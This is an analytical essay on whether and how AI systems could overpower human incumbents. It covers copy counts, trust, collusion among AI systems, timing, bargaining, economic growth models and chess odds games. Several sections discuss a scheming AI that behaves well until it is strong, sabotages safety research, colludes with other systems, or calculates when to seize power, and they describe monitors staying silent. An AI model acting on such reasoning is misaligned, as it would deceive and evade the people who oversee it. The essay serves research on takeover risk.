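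Unlike mice, human owners can notice that someone has broken the law and call the police. The comparison fits better if AI systems also take over the work of the police, courts and army, because people would then depend on AI systems to enforce their rights against AI systems.

### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) makes the best-known case that humans' head start would not protect them even from AI systems that are no smarter than people. The argument relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system already has enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

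Karnofsky's figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needs of advanced AI. He assumed that training would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run on less of it, which might bring their number into the billions.

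The exact number of copies matters little, because even if each one needed ten times as much computation, there would still be 30 million, more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky compares the situation to a planet full of highly skilled humans trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet, who would worry us even though they were not physically here.

Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He explicitly leaves the question of why they would for later, so his argument is about what AI could do. The argument also requires more than a large population of AI systems. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* summarises the other steps: firms quickly adopt the systems across many jobs, people fail to oversee the copies, and the copies concentrate their resources at physical sites where people cannot interfere.

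The last of these is the hardest to take for granted. Human rebels can eat and sleep without the government's permission, but 300 million copies in a company's data centre stop when somebody cuts the power. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for the copies, but argues that such a large population would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown. He may be right about systems that already work throughout the economy, because switching them off would be very expensive. His argument is less convincing for the first year, when one company owns the machines and most of the world doesn't yet depend on the systems.

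Limiting the number of copies would not remove the danger either. If people used only a small part of the world's computing power for human-level AI, the rest would remain available to any system that escaped. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A limit on copies therefore protects people only if they also secure the unused hardware.

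### Tools, trust and access

Comparing 300 million AI workers with 5 billion human ones leaves out the tools the humans would have. Grace calls human-level capability a moving target. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting tool versions of each new ability, agents may never have an overwhelming lead in important tasks.

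Agents would keep some advantages. A given agent may have an ability that no tool matches, perhaps because training for that ability also produces goal-directed behaviour. An agent can also fit every part of a job to the final goal, whereas a tool does its one part without accounting for the rest. Grace claims only that the gap would be smaller, so people would lose control more slowly and could offset the pressure by other means, such as subsidising human involvement.

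Karnofsky replies that the tools themselves might join the attackers. He thinks the attacking systems would be especially likely to win if most of the systems people were relying on for help had joined them. A program that only scans software for flaws is fairly safe to count as a human asset, but a general-purpose agent built on the same model as the attacker may not be.

People can respond to this uncertainty by withholding access. Grace's point about trust applies even to a system with good values, because an employer who cannot verify them still takes a risk. Suppose an AI manager would save a firm $1 million a year but had a 1% annual chance of doing $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the firm should hire it. If the possible damage is $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year and the firm should refuse. Distrust should therefore keep AI out of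 critical positions longer than routine ones.

Firms count only their own losses. If $450 million of the $500 million would fall on other people, the firm's expected loss is back to half a million and it hires the system. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar mismatch when a company decides whether to shut a system down, since the company gets the benefit while the public bears most of the risk of retaliation.

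Competition pushes in the same direction. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, predicts that not deferring to AI will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as systems improve. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, therefore discusses how people could deliberately hand over decisions once they have reason to believe that the systems are not plotting against them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project sees a similar pressure on physical industry. In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argues that whoever first builds a robot economy under superintelligent direction will gain enormous economic and military advantages. If so, the incumbents might rush to build the factories and robots that an AI system lacks.

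Distrust and competition could easily coexist. Hospitals might refuse a system that arms manufacturers adopt within a month. Since a system needs only some of the assets in the table, caution among the people who control chips, weapons and money matters more than average caution across society.

### Corporations as a test case

Grace's comparison with corporations is the best available check on the idea that capable, goal-directed entities tend to take over. Corporations are also in a stronger position than AI systems. They can own property, make contracts and sue, and some employ hundreds of thousands of people. They have used these advantages to influence governments, but none has taken control from humanity.

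Corporations are made of people, which could restrain them. Employees can refuse an order, resign or report a crime. Directors and shareholders need food and breathable air, so no board has a reason to pursue a plan that kills everyone. A corporation also can't think much faster than its staff, which gives regulators and rivals time to react. *Liberty by Design*, a book about AI and free societies, observes that intelligence has so far been "a human power alone". A company that automated its workforce would still have human owners, but far fewer people who could refuse to cooperate or tell a journalist.

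Corporations also face restraints from outside, including competitors, courts, tax authorities and customers who can go elsewhere. A company staffed by AI would also face these. We can't tell how much each kind of restraint has mattered, because every corporation so far has had both internal and external ones. The comparison does show that superhuman ability at many tasks, divergent goals and legal rights are not enough for a takeover. It is less reassuring about a fully automated company, and least reassuring if the courts and competitors are automated too.

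### When to act

A system that cannot win today might win later. Karnofsky expects hostile systems to spend most of their time behaving well, because good behaviour leads people to run more of them and give them more to do. He compares them to a population on the verge of revolt, which avoids isolated, doomed attacks and waits for a chance to act together. There may be warning signs, but such a population can turn to fighting very quickly.

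If this is right, good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence about what it would do when strong. But to wait, a system must have goals that reach far into the future, and Grace thinks many AI systems may care only about near-term results. It must also avoid detection the whole time and still exist when the opportunity comes.

AI companies replace their models often, so the last condition is a serious problem for the system. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates this with a fictional model, CoCo-Q, which in March 2028 wants to seize power but sees no promising opportunity. It sabotages some safety research but never attempts a takeover. Its successor, CoCo-R, arrives in December and eventually seizes power.

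CoCo-Q gains from this only if CoCo-R furthers CoCo-Q's goals. That could happen if the two happen to have similar goals, if CoCo-R repays CoCo-Q for its help, or if CoCo-Q manages to shape CoCo-R's training. Redwood Research doubts that CoCo-Q could depend on any of these. Training could produce many different goals, so the two systems' goals may differ. CoCo-R cannot agree to a bargain before it exists. And if the company failed to give CoCo-Q the goals it intended, CoCo-Q may also fail to give CoCo-R the goals it wants, especially if it has to work in secret.

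If *h* is the annual chance that people replace a system or discover its aims, waiting another year improves its odds only if its chance of success grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose *h* is 40%, which makes that factor about 1.67, and the system would have a 1% chance of success if it acted now. If its chance of success doubles every year, waiting a year raises its overall chance to 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%, so it should wait. If its chance grows by only half each year, waiting lowers its overall chance to 0.6 × 1.5% = 0.9%, so it should act immediately.

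So a system with poor prospects may have more reason to act early than one with good prospects. Even the system whose chances double has only about a 3% chance of success overall. Its best moment to act comes after six years, when it would have a 64% chance of success, but it has less than a 5% chance of lasting that long. If its successors share its goals, however, it loses nothing by being replaced, and if discovery is also unlikely, it can wait until victory is nearly certain. Redwood Research suggests varying the training data and other major elements between generations of models, which would make shared goals less likely.

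Acting must also be better than never acting. If failure would leave the system with nothing, it should act only if its chance of success exceeds the share of its goals that it could achieve under human control. A system with a 3% chance of success would therefore have no reason to act if humans let it achieve even 3% of its goals. Grace notes that for almost any human goal, taking over the universe would take far too many resources to be worth considering, and that the same might be true of many AI goals.

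People could make inaction more attractive. Redwood Research proposes donating to a foundation that represents early AI systems' interests if those systems reveal their misalignment and stop sabotaging safety work. The main obstacle is credibility, since an AI system cannot sue if people break their word. A larger offer can compensate for some doubt, but an implausibly large one looks like a trick. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* would therefore prioritize deals that both sides can complete and verify soon.

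Salib and Goldstein worry that the incumbents' legal power to delete a system could itself provoke an attack. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80% overlap, so it should expect to be deleted. In their model, humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace. They apply the model to moderately powerful systems, which have some chance of winning a war but would run a real risk by fighting one. The model does not describe an early system like CoCo-Q, whose attack would almost certainly fail. It also treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another, so it leaves out the possibility that some AI systems would help people.

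Pressure to act early seems to help the incumbents, because weak systems would fail and reveal the danger. Kraus criticises the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book for assuming that society would not react to such signs. In the story, the company does no real safety testing and nobody suspects that an AI caused a plague. Kraus thinks that job losses, scams and other visible disruption could alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives, and that cheap models could monitor the more capable ones for signs of malice.

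Yudkowsky and Soares ask what people would do after catching a system that acted rashly. The answer matters because deleting every such system leaves those with no hostile aims and those that are better at waiting. Failed attempts help if they lead people to secure their data centres and restrict access for all systems, including those that have never caused trouble.

### Whose side other AI systems would take

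Kraus writes that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other highly competent AI agents with reasons to stop any single agent from taking over. These agents are potentially the incumbents' largest asset, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the incumbents could keep their help. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths who start out in warring factions. The children pay informers from a chest of treasure, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves.

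AI systems might find it easier to trust each other than to trust people. Two systems might inspect each other's inner workings, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly build a third system to represent both. People could not take part, because they wouldn't be able to tell a fair design from one that would cheat them. A system that robbed humans also wouldn't damage its reputation with other systems, because they wouldn't see taking from humans as theft.

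Human checks and balances may depend on people coordinating poorly. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) argues that the US constitution works because politicians have a limited ability to collude. It predicts that AI systems will have better tools for cooperation and will cooperate more with each other than with people.

The engineer Eric Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances that designers can control. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six pairs of these circumstances.

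| Circumstance | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few must take part | Many must take part |
| Effect of defectors | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete |
| Similarity | They share histories and objectives | Their histories differ and objectives conflict |
| Communication | Any pair can communicate freely | Information flows through a few channels |
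| Decisions | They repeat, and actions are visible | Each is a single move that others can hardly observe |
| Knowledge of the above | All of them share it | They lack it |

Drexler argues that the right-hand column is often good engineering anyway. Some systems would compete to propose plans, others would compete to find faults in them, and people would choose among the plans. Specialised agents would carry out the steps, and separate systems would check the results. No individual system would have to be trustworthy.

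A plot among AI systems is far more likely to stay secret if the systems are similar. Suppose that each system invited into a plot has a 90% chance of keeping quiet. If ten systems decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a hundred systems it is about 0.003%. But if they are copies of one model and all respond alike, the chance remains 90% however many there are. Collusion would therefore be far easier among Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies than among Drexler's mixture of rivals.

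An actual economy might fall anywhere between these extremes. The economy will look more like the left-hand column if a few companies supply most of the agents, train them in similar ways and let them exchange messages freely. Drexler's conditions are also easier to impose on systems that only answer questions than on agents that work together for months. Experiments are needed to find out how well AI agents coordinate in practice.

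Some AI systems might prefer to side with humans. Redwood Research describes an early AI choosing between allying with people and allying with a later AI. People have an advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly. Kraus adds that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

The temptation to collude varies, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to peak when people are about to obtain a superintelligence that serves them, because misaligned systems would then be about to lose their last chance at the universe's resources. A monitor that had reliably reported theft for years might stay silent at that point, so its record is better evidence of how it will behave in ordinary work than of how it will behave then.

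### A balance among rivals

People writing about advanced AI have mostly assumed that one system will end up controlling everything. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts that outcome with a long period in which many AI systems have roughly equal power. Rivals of similar strength often leave each other alone because fighting uses up a lot of resources.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AI systems compete for a stock of resources, a war would destroy 20% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% of the stock to each side, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than 40% to war. Trade is another reason for peace. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might gain by leaving them to maintain the server farms while it did more valuable work.

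The same calculation shows how much a balance of power protects the weaker side. If the AI has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% of the resources from war, and humans can expect 4%. Both sides could still prefer a peaceful division, but it would leave humans with between 4% and 24%. If the AI's weapons are so precise that war would destroy only 1% of the resources, that range narrows to about 5% to 6%, so peace can be rational for both sides even when humans lose nearly everything.

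Salib and Goldstein accept that the reasons for peace disappear once an AI can win while losing almost nothing and gains nothing from trade. They think a system would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. Trade could fail sooner if the AI were limited mainly by something people need to survive, such as energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman systems to divide resources among themselves without reserving a share for humans, who could offer little resistance.

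A balance of power can also collapse because one side expects to lose it. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that if an AI takeover seemed credible and imminent, one of the several states with nuclear weapons might strike first and start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise warns that advances in AI could rupture the balance of power between states and make war between great powers more likely. An AI system could benefit from such a war without starting it, although it might lose the data centres and power stations it needs.

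Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that the systems have something to lose by attacking. But a system could use those rights to grow peacefully until it no longer needed to bargain. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, including bans on buying weapons or political influence and on self-improvement without human oversight. Somebody would have to enforce these duties for as long as the system kept growing, and enforcement would get harder if an early lead in wealth or capability tends to widen.

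## Mathematical models of leads that grow and leads that fade

Whether an early lead widens or fades depends on how each side's resources grow. Mathematical models can show what follows from given growth rates and feedbacks, but for advanced AI, modelers have to guess most of the numbers.

### Steady growth at different rates

The simplest model is an invented illustration with two parties, an AI system and the incumbents, who each reinvest what they earn. The system starts with a share *p* of all resources, and its resources grow faster than the incumbents' by *s* a year, compounded continuously. The ratio of its resources to theirs then grows by a factor of e^*s* each year, and the two sides are level after

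ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *s* years.

| Starting share | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 69 years | 14 years | 7 years |
| 0.01% | 92 years | 18 years | 9 years |

If a challenger with a growth-rate advantage of *s* per year starts ten times smaller, it reaches parity only 2.3/*s* years later, so a huge head start protects the incumbents for less time than one might expect. They are much safer if they can keep *s* close to zero.

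In this model, a system's capability affects its share only through net growth, the growth that remains after its owners and the tax authorities take their part. Suppose a system earns 60% a year on the resources it controls, while the incumbents' resources grow by 10%. If it keeps all its earnings, *s* is 0.5 and its share grows from 0.1% to parity in 14 years. If its owners take five-sixths of the earnings, it also grows by 10% and its share stays the same. If they take all the earnings, its share shrinks because only the incumbents' resources are growing.

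Grace's hypothesis that intelligence leads to more control requires *s* to stay positive until the system catches up. After seven of the 14 years, the system would already hold about 3% of the world's resources, which the incumbents would probably notice.

### Growth that speeds up

When everyone's resources grow at the same steady rate, shares stay fixed. A lead can still widen if growth gets faster as an economy gets bigger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could have this effect, because an economy could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.)

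The essay illustrates this with economies whose growth rate is proportional to their size, so that output after *t* years is

Y(*t*) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*).

Suppose that a leader starts with an output of 60 and a follower with 40, and that each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The leader initially grows by 3% a year and the follower by 2%. After 30 years the leader produces 600 and the follower 100. After 33 years the leader produces 6,000 and the follower about 118. A few months later the leader's output becomes infinite under this formula, so the formula can only describe growth before it reaches some physical limit.

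Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it could not outgrow everyone else if the other three-quarters traded freely with each other. A country or bloc would need to produce more than half of world output before it could do that. Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly take the United States past half, and that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

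Davidson finds the objection from copying harder to answer. A leader has to discover new technologies, but followers can buy the products and take them apart. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. For example, American AI systems might instruct workers in German factories, and the robots they built would then be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying, which would cost it a lot of income in the short run.

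A single company would find this even harder. Forethought gives the example of an AI company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, but if it doubled every year, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling soon after AGI, but later came to think that fast enough growth was more plausible if a burst of AI self-improvement came first. The company would also need the government not to intervene.

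### A model of two competing economies

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, combined several of these feedbacks. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- technology quality (*x*), or how good their AI and other production methods are
- deployment (*z*), or how much work they have AI do
- hardware (*h*), or how much AI they have the capacity to run
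- capital (*k*), or how many other machines and buildings they have per person.

Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

income gap = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*).

The leader first enjoys a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware. After this fades, the gaps change at the following yearly rates:

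- technology: λ₁*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- deployment: ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if it does)
- hardware: μ × (income gap) + λ₃*h*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | How a technology gap feeds or shrinks itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
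| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means the follower catches up if nothing else interferes. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves every five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI speeds up further improvement enough to outweigh copying, as in an intelligence explosion.

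In the fast-capital version, investors immediately supply as much capital as each bloc's productivity justifies, and the income gap becomes *x* + *z*. In the slow version, the capital gap moves 7–12% of the way toward the income gap each year.

By Sytsma's definition, a leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when these feedbacks make even a small gap grow. If hardware is plentiful, gaps shrink only when both of these conditions hold:

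λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

The second condition compares how fast advantages fade with how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other. If capital adjusts slowly, the effect on incomes is delayed, but an unstable pair of gaps remains unstable.

If hardware is scarce and capital is fast, deployment depends on hardware, and gaps shrink only when

λ₂ < τ, λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ.

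A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader down but may not stop its lead from growing, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. If capital is slow as well, λ₂ must still be less than τ, and the technology, hardware and capital gaps must together satisfy a more complicated stability condition.

### A lead without self-improving AI

One of Sytsma's archetypes for the model, the "development flywheel", diverges even though advantages fade quickly. All three λs are −0.2, AI is only as productive as a human worker, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Using AI makes it much better, and better AI leads to much more use. The gap grows because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is far greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

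The growing gap in deployment soon reaches the hardware limit, but the leader keeps buying more hardware because μ is 0.1 in this archetype. The scarce-hardware condition is not met, since 0.02 does not exceed 0.09, and the gap continues to grow, though more slowly.

In the "scaling wall" archetype, advantages fade a little faster and the two feedbacks are weak, so the blocs return to parity. The "stable gap" archetype falls in between. With β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and every λ at −0.15, the blocs would diverge if hardware were plentiful, but a shortage prevents this.

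### How often the lead grew

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew each uncertain value uniformly at random from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

| Head start | Runs in which gaps shrank (fast / slow capital) | Runs with a hundredfold income gap (fast / slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
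| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

On average, the gaps shrank in 21% of runs, grew slowly in 28% and reached a hundredfold difference in income in 51%. In the slow-growth runs, the leader's income was typically only about 30% higher at the end. Going from parity to a hundredfold gap in 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had hardly any effect on whether gaps grew at all, as expected, since the stability conditions don't include the size of the initial lead.

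These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for λ₁. Five-eighths of the range is positive, and the stability conditions cannot hold when λ₁ is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were therefore bound to diverge, and 1,942 of them reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. In this model, extreme dominance therefore occurs in most runs if a technology lead feeds itself, but rarely if the lead fades.

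The top of the range comes from a series of guesses. Research suggests that automating AI research could speed up software progress three- to sixfold, and Sytsma used a speed-up of about four. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying.

The equations also exaggerate how large a lead can grow. Because the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs grows steadily, the ratio itself grows at an ever faster rate. With λ₁ at 0.25 and no other feedback, a 10% technology lead becomes a hundredfold lead in about 16 years and more than a millionfold lead in 20. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but remain finite instead of growing without limit.

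Of the 82 extreme cases without self-improvement, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and only two from the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually exhausted the available hardware. In a plain-language summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach a hundredfold gap was about ten years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it.

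### Acting early or late

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The more aggressive policy, "full-stack denial", represents measures such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its data-centre construction. Without self-improving AI, a weak version prevented a hundredfold gap in 30% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one, and a strong version did so in 93%. With self-improving AI, the figures were 3% and 12%. Limiting how widely the leader could sell its AI was much less effective, preventing at most 19% of such gaps without self-improvement and 1% with it.

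When AI could improve itself, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower acted before the gap reached fivefold. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, which the results support best for self-improving AI. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while weak denial that began at the same time failed to prevent most extreme gaps.

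### From rival economies to AI against people

In Sytsma's model, both blocs control their AI, so no systems escape or pursue goals of their own. Sytsma also assumes that AI can do any human job and that no alliances form. The model tracks income rather than military or political power, and higher income may not bring more of either. Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its will.

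Applying the model to AI systems competing against people is therefore an inference, and it has two difficulties. The AI systems could reinvest the income they earn only if they kept it. They would also start ahead in some respects and far behind in others, whereas Sytsma's leader starts level or ahead in every respect.

In the development flywheel model, with its numbers and scarce hardware, a hardware lead counts about three and a half times as much as an equally large technology lead in determining who pulls ahead. A party with technology twice as good as its rival's but only half the hardware would therefore fall behind. In this example, the feedbacks would favour the incumbents unless the AI systems also controlled the incumbents' hardware.

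The model fits gradual displacement better than sudden takeover, because a bloc that wants to outgrow its rival has a strong reason to hand more work to AI.

### How copying closes a gap

Copying tends to become less useful as the follower catches up, but Sytsma represents it with a single number. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that progresses partly through its own research and partly by copying a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. In the main example, copying closes about 10.6% of the gap per month. Copying alone would halve the gap every six and a half months but never fully close it.

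In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan does not present these numbers as estimates of what any country can do.

A follower may also be able to close the same lead faster later. Suppose both sides pause but keep adding chips. After two years, the gap in capability is unchanged, but a follower that secretly resumed would close it in under six months instead of 12. A leader that measured only the capability gap would think it was as safe as before.

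Copying can also benefit the leader. In one scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), no bloc can sustain accelerating progress alone, because each advance leads on average to fewer than one further advance within the same bloc. Exchange between the leading blocs raises the average to about 1.15, which is enough to sustain acceleration. A leader that cut off this exchange to protect its lead could end that acceleration.

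According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. On individual tests, the gap may have narrowed partly because both countries' models were approaching the maximum score.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

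In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if AI progress took years rather than days. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) restates the argument and then criticises it. In the review, a "soft takeoff" is roughly the Industrial Revolution happening 10 to 100 times faster.

The argument assumes that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of about 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed should shrink to between three years and about four months. Companies often have leads of this length. A leading AI project might keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries, since spies would have only one organisation to steal from and little time. It could also attract more talent and money, and lobby for rules that hold back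 its competitors.

The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and one project has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the others will match those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project needs 3,000 secret ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. So although a shorter lead was enough for domination, it was no easier to get.

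Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This represents projects that keep all their discoveries secret. If the projects make only 10% of their new discoveries themselves and get the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

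Kokotajlo thought the flaw overturned the original argument, but that its conclusion was still possible. He thought a single company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had criticised the original post, agreed that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that the company could take control of the government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it, probably after AI systems the company had built or bought had taken control of the company itself.

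In 2025 comments on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that if only the leader has superintelligence, its rivals must still reverse-engineer its products at human speed, and the products will be obsolete by the time they finish. If progress is a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead is like 50 years of ordinary military progress. Kokotajlo also argued that the leader would have fewer human employees who could be bribed or leak secrets.

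Davidson objected that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with more clues. This is convincing if the followers have AI of similar quality, and Kokotajlo accepted that copying might then go almost a hundred times faster. They still disagreed about whether followers would get such AI. Davidson thought competing American companies might sell it to German manufacturers, whereas Kokotajlo expected a company with a clear lead to keep its best systems for itself.

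They also disagreed about how much the leader would need other people's factories and expertise. Davidson suggested that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with a rival. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence could hack the company, buy it or bribe its staff.

Kokotajlo still gave some weight to resources. In one example, Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead in an intelligence explosion, with 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. Kokotajlo withdrew this example while writing it, because the United States would probably catch up quickly, and replaced it with one in which the United States would still need six months to develop superintelligence.

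## Board games in which the stronger player starts behind

Nobody can test Kokotajlo's guesses about how much computing power would make up for a six-month lead, because that contest has never taken place. Chess players regularly play a much smaller version of it. When two players of very different strength want a close game, the stronger one may start without one or more pieces, a handicap called *odds*. Chess has standard measures of both skill and material, and players can change the material while their skill stays the same, so odds games are the closest thing we have to a controlled experiment on skill against resources.

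### What ratings predict for an even game

Chess players measure skill with the *Elo rating*, which rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. Masters have ratings of about 2200, international masters about 2400, and grandmasters 2500 or more. If *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player should expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

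points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 400 points below the opponent should score about 9%. Each further 400 points cuts the expected score roughly tenfold.

In 2023 the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, asked how much extra material would make up for a huge gap in skill. titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a chess program (or "engine") with an estimated rating of 3549, about 700 points above the best human. With a 2,449-point gap, titotal should score 1 / (1 + 10^6.12) points per game, or about one win in 1.3 million games if draws are ignored. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and titotal thought the real chance was probably lower.

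### An amateur with an extra queen

Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to titotal when it played without its queen, and two out of four without its two bishops. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win, a success rate of about 2%. Stockfish won all of the few games it played without a knight.

titotal's strategy was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one, so a full set is worth 39 points. Stockfish without its queen has 30, which gives the human 30% more. If the players then exchange all their bishops and knights, the human has 27 points against 18, or 50% more. The lead is still nine points, but there is less left on the board for the stronger player to use, and fewer ways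 for the weaker one to fall into a trap.

An extra rook helped titotal far less than two extra bishops did, though it is nominally worth only one point less. Rooks start in the corners and usually become useful late in the game, so in the opening titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. The incumbents' resources may have the same weakness, since an army or a court helps them only if they can use it before the outcome is settled.

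Resources also help less if their owner doesn't know how to use them. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of around international master strength, about 600 to someone rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even when he played without a queen.

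titotal's target was an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that there was no point in discussing the details because we cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that the same reasoning would make it "obvious" that Stockfish could win without its queen. The reply also limits the argument that we can predict the winner without predicting the moves, because that prediction assumes a roughly even start.

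One reader pointed to strategy video games, in which designers often give the computer large amounts of extra resources at the hardest settings. Humans, the more intelligent side, reliably win anyway. Only some head starts are big enough to offset the other side's greater intelligence, and titotal's experiment turned out to be a poor guide to how big they have to be.

### Engines built to play from behind

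Stockfish is extremely good at chess but not at recovering from a lost position against a fallible human. An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so its search does little to favor the moves a human would find hardest to answer. It may even trade pieces when titotal wanted it to.

The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The stronger side must often accept being even further behind to get any chance of winning, for example by giving up a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece.

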